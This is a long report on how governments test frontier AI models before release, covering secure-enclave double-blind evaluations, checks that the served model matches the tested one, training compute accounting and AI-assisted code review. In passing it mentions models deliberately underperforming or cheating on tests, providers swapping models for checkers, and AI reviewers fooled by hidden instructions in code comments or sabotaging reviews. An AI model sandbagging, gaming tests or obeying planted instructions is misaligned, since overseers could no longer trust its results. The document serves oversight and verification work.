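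On September 1 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of American organisations and did not give it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible.

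Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", Mint reported. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

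The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with that model first. It is also unclear whether AISI missed the three September 22 models altogether. ITPro asked both companies but had no reply when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Once a model was on general sale, AISI could presumably have used it like any customer, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the launch.

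The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed the decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Indian Express reported that he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the models, so it remained unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

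Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring it about, according to NDTV Profit. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was still confident AISI would be able to test the newest models. The Zero Energy results in December showed that AISI again had access to current OpenAI models with their safeguards off.

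No law changed during these weeks, and the White House is not known to have issued a formal order. The White House made a request, Anthropic appears to have complied, and AISI had no right of access that it could enforce against either. The institute is a research body. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when a member of Parliament's upper house asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, the minister's reply stressed its scientific research. AISI regained access through diplomacy, and a country with less influence in Washington might have waited much longer.

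The contract drafted for A and B would have helped somewhat. Its paragraph on the host government applies only when that government "forbids" something, so it would not have covered a request. The developer would still have owed B a test before release, and complying with the request would have breached the contract. The developer might well have complied anyway, since few companies want to annoy their own government. B should extend the paragraph to informal requests, requiring the developer to report them within 24 hours and keep the untested model out of B's market.

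A's government has a reasonable interest in testing first. If a new model can break into well-defended networks, officials will want to protect their own systems before more people have the model. But B has systems to protect too, and the White House request, as reported, had no deadline. A could promise to finish its review within 15 business days and then let B test the same version before release.

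A could also offer B its test results, but these would only partly replace a test by B. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Each government will keep some of that knowledge to itself, so A's testers may not look for the things that worry B most.

If access stops anyway, B can still download models with public weights and test them at home. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. B could learn from such tests roughly what closed models could do half a year before, and what attackers can now do without anyone's permission. The tests would not cover the safeguards on the developer's new model, so B's hospitals should not buy that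 model until the institute has tested it.

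## Can a model be tested while both the weights and the questions stay secret?

In an ordinary remote test, B's 100 cyber tasks pass through the developer's servers in readable form, and B has to trust the developer not to keep them. The alternative is to run the model on the tasks inside a machine that neither side can look into and that releases only the result. In 2026 two outside testers did this with one of Google's commercial models. The cryptography behind such tests is well established, but it's less clear whether the hardware would withstand an attack by a government.

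### Fingerprints, signatures and sealed chips

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits whether the file holds one question or a trillion weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code. The developer can therefore give B the fingerprint of its weights without disclosing them. An outsider who guesses the wording of a short task can confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint, but B can prevent this by adding random characters to each task before computing its fingerprint.

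A digital signature shows who issued a statement. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the statement.

A secure enclave combines these tools with a special chip. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, then destroys that key when the enclave stops. Someone who copies the memory while the enclave is running gets only encrypted data.

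This would not help B if the program inside sent the tasks to the developer, so B also needs attestation, which shows which program is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next layer before handing control to it, and the chip signs a report listing all the fingerprints. B supplies a fresh random number that the report must include, which stops the developer from reusing an old one. B then compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. To work out the right fingerprints independently, B or someone it trusts needs the source code and a way of building it that always produces an identical file.

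B can't check everything this way, because Intel and AMD keep the lowest-level software on their processors secret. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection fails if the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer work together, or if the manufacturer mishandles its keys. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes using the same technology to judge grant applications, adds that attestation depends on an up-to-date list of expected fingerprints.

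### Running the 100 tasks

With an enclave, the test that the developer in A promised to B could go like this:

1. The institute writes a program that gives the model the tasks, grades the answers and adds up the score. Both sides read and approve it. To check that everything works together, the developer can first supply a fake model and the institute a few invented tasks.
2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This gives it one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
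3. Each side separately asks for an attestation and checks it against the approved software.
4. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just created. The developer uses it to encrypt the weights, and the institute uses it to encrypt the tasks and grading rules. Only the enclave can decrypt either file.
5. The enclave takes the fingerprints of both files. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that does this once for the weights, at start-up, and includes the result in every later statement.
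6. Once both sides have given final approval, the enclave runs the test, releases a signed score, deletes the files and shuts down.

The signed result can take the form

$$\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(h(M),\ h(T),\ h(Q),\ R,\ n\big),$$

where $k$ is the enclave's private key, $h$ gives a fingerprint, $M$ is the model, $T$ the test program, $Q$ the set of tasks, $R$ the score and $n$ B's random number. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing a similar statement in a public log. The developer then has proof that B didn't change a 20 into a 21, though it has never seen the tasks. B has proof of which weights produced the score, but needs other evidence that the same weights are running in its hospitals.

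*Attestable Audits* also allows the enclave to compress the model before the test and sign a statement linking the compressed version to the original. Compression saves memory, but the compressed model may do slightly worse, so B should ask which version it's testing.

Approving the software is often the hardest step, because B needs to read the developer's code for running the model, and that code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest that the developer black out the sensitive lines and that a separate program check that they use only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of the listed operations can send data out of the enclave, so B knows that the hidden code can't leak B's tasks. However, the hidden code could still use permitted arithmetic to make the model's answers worse, so B can't be sure that it is testing the model at full strength.

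The contract also has to cover runs that the developer stops early. These should not count as tests, and B should be able to demand another run.

### Where the machine should stand

If the enclave is in B or a third country, the developer has to send its weights abroad, even if they're encrypted. If it's in A, only B's tasks cross the border. Putting it in A is usually better, since B can replace leaked tasks but the developer can't recall stolen weights.

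It's debatable whether sending the tasks this way legally counts as a transfer. An exemption like the American one for end-to-end encrypted files may not apply, because the chip in A has to decrypt the tasks to use them. The institute could argue that nobody in A has received the tasks, because nobody there can read them. A regulator could answer that the encryption wasn't end to end, because the readable text exists on A's territory, in a machine belonging to somebody else.

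This uncertainty matters less for tasks than for weights, because B's own law restricts what leaves B. The institute can ask its own government for a licence, and would be wise to do so for any task that contains a working attack.

Once the tasks arrive, A's law applies to them too. A court or security service in A could order the operator to hand over the machine. A seizure that cut the power would achieve little, because the temporary key would disappear and the tasks would become unreadable. An order to keep the machine running while specialists tried to break into it would be more dangerous, and B couldn't prevent one by contract. If A can get the tasks out of the chip, B has in effect transferred them to A.

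### How much a score gives away

How much information leaves the enclave depends on what the two sides allow out. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits.

| What leaves the enclave | The most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Whether the score was above 20 | 1 bit |
| The score | 6.7 bits |
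| Pass or fail on each of the 100 tasks | 100 bits |
| Full transcripts, at 10,000 words a task | Roughly 15 million bits, if each word can be any of about 30,000 |

These limits hold whatever either side has hidden in its code. To copy a model with a trillion 8-bit weights by smuggling them out in the scores, B would need more than a trillion runs. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into 39 scores, so both sides should use new keys for every test. They should also make each run last a fixed time, because anything an outsider can observe, including how long the test took, works as an extra output.

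The developer can learn from scores as well. If it could test as many versions of its model as it liked, it could release the one that scored lowest, without seeing any of the tasks. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading developer did something similar on the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where it tried 27 private versions and published the best result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta. B should therefore limit the number of runs and act on the highest score among closely related versions.

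A score is also imprecise, and B needs to allow for this when it sets the threshold. If a model can solve a share $p$ of all tasks like B's, the standard error of its score on $n$ of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

for a model that can solve 20%, or 4 points out of 100. The error is larger if many of the tasks resemble one another. A model that can really solve 25% of such tasks has about a 15% chance of scoring 20 or less, and so of avoiding the second test. For a model that can solve 30%, the chance is under 2%.

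B can build in a margin by lowering the trigger. If any score above 13 leads to the second test, a model that can really solve more than 20% will avoid that test less than 5% of the time. But a model that can solve only 10% would have about a 12% chance of facing an unnecessary second test. The developer might accept this, since the second test delays a release but doesn't forbid it.

With 400 tasks the standard error would fall to 2 points, but B would have to write 300 more good ones. Running the same 100 again would average out some of the randomness in the model's answers, but it wouldn't reduce the error from B's choice of tasks.

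### What the trials have shown

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran in 2024. The three organizations used one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. They tested GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years before, instead of a secret Anthropic model. The questions came from five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, rather than from AISI's confidential set.

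The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and most of the rest was spent agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve a test and run it in an enclave, but not that they would trust the enclave with anything valuable. The researchers could also see the model's full design. The nonprofit OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had missed the main goal of protecting real secrets on both sides.

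Two testers evaluated a Google model in 2026 while its weights and their questions both stayed secret, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a safety test called AILuminate. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Its trial is the closest precedent for A and B, because a government institute tested a foreign company's closed model and neither side handed over its secret.

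The AVERI test ran on a single H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at under 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's measurements of the chip. As in 2024, the human work, here legal agreements and code review, took more time and effort than the computing.

The trial also fell short of its design. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could neither read nor restrict. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes secret signing keys. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation.

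Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and the service that attested the enclave. This was acceptable for partners trying out a method, but it left AVERI relying heavily on Google's honesty. For a test that could delay a product launch, B should insist that a company other than the developer run the cloud, and B should either check the attestation or choose who does.

The model's encrypted answers left the enclave, not just a score. AVERI decrypted and graded them itself, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research. Nobody published a safety score, so outsiders learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

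B's test would be much larger. Holding a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes at least 13 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that the H100's protected mode worked on only one chip at a time. According to Harack and colleagues, NVIDIA advertises that its newer Blackwell chips can protect large groups of chips at close to normal speed. Trask and colleagues name protected groups of chips as their next milestone.

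B's tasks are also more complicated than single prompts. A test like AISI's Zero Energy needs a simulated network, which B would have to put inside the protected machines too. Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme for sealed testing can't by itself cover models that use outside tools such as the internet.

NIST has announced that it will work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and owners of test data, and will use the results to inform voluntary standards. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include researchers from the United States and China, treats tests that are blind on both sides as the ideal, but says that what auditors have put in place lags behind what is possible.

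### Could mathematics replace the chip?

Two techniques could protect the weights and tasks without a sealed chip. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. B would encrypt its tasks, and the developer would run the model on them and return encrypted answers that only B could decrypt. The weights would never leave the developer's machines, and B would not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

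Secure multi-party computation splits every number between two or more parties. To split 7, a program might give 52 to one party and −45 to the other. Each party sees only a random-looking number, but the two add up to 7. The parties can add split numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

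This makes the method extremely slow. PUMA, a research system from 2023, split a model with 7 billion weights between three servers and needed about five minutes for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take three and a half days. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run in the Zero Energy test used 73.1 million tokens, which would take nearly 700 years at that rate, or about eight months on a system a thousand times faster. The comparison is rough, because models read text faster than they write it and researchers have improved the methods since, but the models that B most needs to test are also far larger. Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages but makes each step of arithmetic require far more computation, so it doesn't solve the problem for large models either.

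Neither technique proves that the developer used the right model. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle do that by showing that a computation was correct without disclosing its inputs. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that such proofs needed far too much computing power to use at scale.

These methods are practical for small calculations. For instance, two institutes could use one to check whether their scores for a model differ by more than 5 points, without either disclosing its score. For the test itself, an enclave, which reduces speed by 5%, is the only realistic choice of the three.

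Both sides can also rely on a third party they trust, which requires no new technology. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a third party that receives the model and questions in readable form and runs the test. It is hard to find one that a leading developer would trust with its weights.

### When a government controls the machine

The main objection to enclaves is that they may not withstand an attack by a state. A cloud company that wants to stay in business has little reason to attack its own machines, but a government can keep a machine for as long as it likes, study it in a specialised laboratory and give orders to companies on its territory. NVIDIA doesn't claim that the H100's protection would survive a sophisticated physical attack. Scher and Thiergart thought the method was nearly solved in theory for simple tests, but doubted that existing chips were secure enough for checks between states,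 partly because the chips had seen too little real-world testing.

If such an attack succeeded, A could learn B's test tasks. A false score would be worse, because it would carry a genuine signature and B would act on it.

B also can't rule out a flaw built into the chip. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American, so if A is the United States, its government has legal power over the manufacturer as well as the machine, and B can't count on the manufacturer acting independently of A. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for checks that rely on the chip itself. Inspection doesn't help much, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. They also know of no way to prove that two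 chips are identical, so taking some chips apart wouldn't tell B whether the others were sound.

One reply is that an enclave only has to be better than what B has now. In an ordinary remote test, the developer can read the tasks without attacking anything. An enclave that only a well-funded intelligence agency could open would keep the tasks from the developer's engineers and from most thieves. This argument works as long as B uses tasks whose leak it could tolerate. If B trusts the enclave enough to send its most sensitive tasks, it could end up worse off.

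B and the developer could also guard the room together. Harack and colleagues describe how both sides could inspect the machines when they are installed, seal them, and watch them with cameras and other sensors that detect tampering but can't reveal what the machines are computing. The machines could also answer coded messages every few seconds, so nobody could remove one unnoticed. A's government could still seize the room by force, but B would know and could reject the score and stop using the tasks.

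For rivals, Harack and colleagues favour a data centre in a neutral country. Both sides would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might keep the power to wipe the memory if somebody attacked the building to get the data. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin at once, but admit that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. The developer would also have to send its encrypted weights abroad, which A might forbid. A jointly guarded room in A would avoid that and would probably suit allies better.

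Better hardware could eventually reduce the need for guards. One design puts an ordinary AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second, secure processor that controls what the AI chip may do. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues reported that researchers had yet to produce well-tested open designs for secure AI chips, or small computing clusters that both sides can secure. Simpler chips would be easier to inspect but slower.

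Today's enclaves are probably good enough for allies if a separate company runs the machine and B can replace its tasks. Between rivals, a score from a machine that only the other side controls is little more reliable than the other side's word.

### What a score can't show

A perfectly secure enclave would run a badly designed test as reliably as a good one. If AISI's cyber tests had produced only a number, the institute would have been unlikely to notice that models were cheating or that the Zero Energy network contained a mistake.

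The opposite error is more dangerous. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer may deliberately make its model do badly in a test, and that a model may do so by itself. The enclave would then certify the low score with a genuine signature and the right weights, but B would still underestimate what the model can do.

B could ask to see all the transcripts, as AVERI did with Gemini's answers. The developer may object because the transcripts would show in detail how its model works through cyberattacks with safeguards off. As a compromise, the enclave could choose five of the 100 transcripts at random and release them to B alone. If a fault affected 30 of the tasks, B would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it affected only three, the chance would be 14%, so a sample this small is useful for finding widespread faults but would probably miss rare ones.

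B can get further evidence without seeing more of the model. It can first run a public model in the same enclave. If B knows that this model solves about 12 of the tasks and the enclave reports 3, something is wrong with the test program. B can also include easy tasks that much weaker models solve. A powerful model that fails them is probably not trying, or its developer has interfered with it. Each check adds only a few bits to what leaves the enclave.

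Sometimes B will need to train the model briefly as well as question it. Scher and Thiergart think an enclave could support this, but the two sides would find it much harder to agree in advance on which code may run and what B may see.

If no program can settle a doubt, Harack and colleagues suggest letting a person look at the secret material inside a neutral data centre and send out a single yes or no. This allows human judgement while releasing only one bit of information. But nobody can wipe the person's memory after the test, so Harack and colleagues also consider restrictions such as a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company and, in the most extreme cases, living for years at an isolated site.

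## How can a partner abroad check that the promise is still being kept?

A signed score from an enclave covers only one model on one day, and the model served to B's hospitals over the network could change after that. B therefore needs regular evidence that the hospitals are still getting the model it tested. If the two sides later agree to limit training or research as well, B will have to check activities that happen entirely outside its territory, and the evidence for those is much weaker.

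### Is the model in use the one B tested?

B can check a model's identity in four ways without receiving the weights.

| Method | What B sees | What stays hidden | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching fingerprints | A short code for the weights file | The weights | Ready for files; linking the code to the running model needs attestation |
| Repeated questions through the public interface | Ordinary answers | Everything else | Ready, but weak against small changes |
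| Re-running sampled replies | How many replies fit the declared model | The weights and other users' prompts | Ready for public weights; at the pilot stage for closed ones |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof that a particular model produced a reply | The weights, though not always the model's design | Research prototypes |

Comparing fingerprints takes almost no effort, but B has to compare the right versions. The capability test used a version that had not been trained to refuse requests, so its weights differ from those of the model on sale. B should compare the model on sale with the one that passed the safeguard test. If the capability score was so low that no safeguard test took place, B has nothing to compare the model on sale with. The contract should therefore require the developer to register a fingerprint for every release and let B rerun some of its tasks on that version. The filters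 that screen prompts and answers need their own fingerprints.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the developer has the right file. The developer could send B the right fingerprint and run a different model, unless a sealed chip attests to what is running. Honest developers cause mismatches too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's routine changes can break the link between the tested model and the served one, even when the provider considers them the same. B can't tell from a mismatch whether an update matters, so it has to ask what changed and repeat some of the tests.

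B can also question the model through its public interface, without the developer's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test in which the tester asks the model an everyday question many times and looks only at the first token of each answer. The tester then checks whether each token appears about as often as it does in answers from a genuine copy. A dishonest provider would find it hard to imitate those frequencies without running the real model. The paper cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the published weights. Some of the 11 may only have been running a compressed version instead of the original to save money.

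B has no genuine copy of a closed model, so it would have to record the frequencies during the official test and compare later answers with them. This should work well for detecting a wholesale swap. *Referential Security* describes a method that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. However, researchers cited in the same paper found such methods unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions, which might include a little extra training on one dangerous subject.

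The test also fails if the developer recognises the tester. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes how a provider could serve one model to its users and use a different model to answer every check. B should therefore ask its questions through ordinary customer accounts, ideally the hospitals' own, and mix them with normal traffic.

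### Checking 300 replies

A developer can't prepare for a check if it has to commit to a record of its replies before it knows which ones B will choose. Suppose the developer logs every prompt from B's hospitals and every reply, and sends B a fingerprint of each day's log. At the end of the month, B picks 300 entries at random. A computer in A that both sides trust runs the declared model on those prompts and reports how many of the logged replies are consistent with that model.

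If a share $f$ of the replies came from another model, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^n = 1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

for $f$ = 1% and $n$ = 300. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 replies are enough for a million or a billion. The size of the fraud matters a great deal.

| Share of replies from another model | Chance that 300 checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
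|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the check detects every wrong reply. If it detects only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. If it wrongly flags one correct reply in 1,000, an honest developer will have at least one apparent violation in about a quarter of all months. B should therefore respond to a single mismatch by checking more replies rather than claiming damages.

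B must choose the 300 entries itself, after it has received the fingerprints. If the developer drew the sample, it could keep drawing until it got one with no bad replies, which would take about 20 attempts on average. The log must also be complete. The hospitals can test this by keeping copies of some replies and checking that they appear in the log.

Re-running a prompt may not reproduce the logged reply, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different chips, and one changed word can change everything after it. *DiFR* (2025) compares the logged reply, word by word, with what a trusted copy of the model would have predicted, and allows for small differences. Anyone can use the method now on a model with public weights. For a closed model, the trusted copy has to stay in A, in an enclave or a jointly guarded room.

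### Proving a reply without showing the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, B wouldn't need a trusted copy. The developer publishes a commitment, which identifies the exact weights as a fingerprint would, and later proves mathematically that those weights produced a given reply. Such proofs still take too much computation for everyday traffic, but the amount needed has fallen enough to make spot checks realistic.

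Anthropic published a prototype called FlashProve on November 2, 2026. It tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

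Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally, so no developer will do it for every customer. But B needs only 300 proofs a month. For a model like Maverick and requests of 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce them in about 47 minutes. B would download 5.6 GB and spend an hour and a half checking them.

The bigger obstacle is that these proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while companies normally serve versions that use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version to B's hospitals, and B would have to run its 100 tasks on that version too, because otherwise the proof would identify a model B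 had never tested.

FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens at a time, far less than a long medical record, and it hides the weights but not the model's design. According to Infobae, the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The team proved the protocol secure using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but doesn't guarantee that the running code matches the protocol it proved secure.

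*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a whole reply, including the random choices between possible words. A 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights costs 6.4 cents. Each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so the system suits public models. Converting the model to whole-number arithmetic also changes it somewhat. In one test, the converted model and the original chose the same next token 86% of the time.

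*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary arithmetic and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. The check can catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for the promised one, but not one that makes small changes. Lowering the share that a provider could skip from a half to a tenth raises the number of pieces from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work by 6.6. The system has produced full proofs only for small models, and Song has not finished the mathematical argument that its newest version keeps the weights secret.

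*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses sampling, which cuts the proving time for a model with 7 billion weights from over six minutes to a few milliseconds. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model would be unlikely to accept this method.

### Did training stay within the declared limits?

The promise to B covers only release, so the developer can train any model as long as nobody outside the company uses it. Suppose the developer also agrees to tell B before it starts any training run of more than $10^{25}$ operations, the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. To check this, B has to know what all the developer's chips are doing. Keeping track of this is called compute accounting.

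An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40% of that. In 90 days, 10,000 of these chips therefore do about

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, three times the limit. A developer with 100,000 chips could do ten times as much. B could rule out a secret run there only if it could account for about 97% of the chips' work.

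The number of chips is relatively easy to check. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately by sending people to count the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A chip's location could also be checked by having it answer coded messages from servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware methods for readiness, cites an estimate that such a location system would cost less than $1 million over several years. B would learn how many chips there are and roughly where they are, but not what they are being used for.

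Power meters also show roughly how hard the chips are working. Ten thousand H100s at full load draw about 7 megawatts, before cooling. Power use alone doesn't show whether they are training a model or answering customers. Software can often tell these apart if it also has data on network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari cites a classifier that recognised training with 95% accuracy, but the operators weren't trying to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion or published how often power readings alone raise false alarms.

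Network traffic is more revealing, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Sending a two-byte adjustment for each of a trillion weights takes 2 terabytes, while a 1,000-word answer takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent secret training. Chips would be split into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and outside connections that could carry answers to customers but would be too slow for a large training run. B would have to inspect the equipment but wouldn't need to see any code. The method may not work for long, since Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

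Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that record a random sample of traffic so that a trusted computer can compare it with the jobs the developer declared. The strongest version would record everything that passes between chips, but manufacturers would first have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Taps also can't read encrypted traffic unless someone shares the key.

B can check whether a declared job took place by having parts of it rerun inside A. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights every hour, together with the data and settings for the next hour, and sends B fingerprints of each. B later picks some hours at random. For each one, a trusted cluster starts from the saved weights, repeats the hour's work and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. B supplies and guards the chips in this cluster, while the developer controls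 what information leaves the building. B sees only whether each hour matched.

A 90-day run contains 2,160 such hours. If B repeats 22 of them, or about 1%, it has a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 13% of the run. But a cluster of 100 chips would need about three months to repeat 22 hours of work by 10,000 chips. B could check shorter stretches to spread the same effort more widely across the run. A dishonest developer might also invent saved copies that pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

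Engineers have begun to build these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, a much smaller scale than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

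Zero-knowledge proofs would make the trusted cluster unnecessary, but they are far too slow for training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving a 90-day run on the same machines would take almost 250 years.

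*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the finished model does as well as its developer claims on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof for a 512-token test takes about 131 seconds. Because the proof doesn't cover training, this time doesn't depend on how long training took, but the proof also can't show whether the developer stayed under $10^{25}$ operations.

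### Can software look for forbidden research?

Limits on research are even harder to check, because a few people with an idea and a small computer can make progress. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could enforce an international ban on research that makes the most advanced AI more capable. Such a ban goes far beyond the promise to B, but an agreement to slow down AI that builds better AI would raise the same problem.

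Scher lists 28 methods, and one of the most promising for known developers is AI-assisted code review. An AI system would read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and might report only findings about compliance. For example, it could report that a program breaks the rules because it contains a new training algorithm, without showing anyone the program. IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes a similar AI inspector whose memory the two sides would wipe after each inspection.

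The review could fail in several ways:

- The developer might leave out the forbidden code. B would have to confirm that the code under review is also the code running on the chips, and that a review happens every time it should.
- Someone might trick the reviewer, for instance by hiding instructions to it in a program's comments.
- The reviewer might be bad at the job, or might sabotage it deliberately.
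- A finding might disclose too much. If B learns that the developer has a new training algorithm, it has learned a trade secret.

B would worry that a reviewer built by A would overlook violations, and A would worry that one built by B would leak its secrets. They could instead choose a model with public weights that both have examined, run it on a sealed computer and limit its output to a few fixed answers. B could then test the reviewer by asking a trusted group to plant programs that break the rules. If it finds 18 of 20, B can estimate that it misses roughly one in ten violations like the planted ones, but not how often it misses other kinds.

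Developers already use AI to look for bugs and security flaws in code, which means much of the software for such a review exists. But they can't yet convince a suspicious outsider that the review is complete and that the reviewer is reliable.

Even a perfect reviewer would miss work outside the declared companies. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

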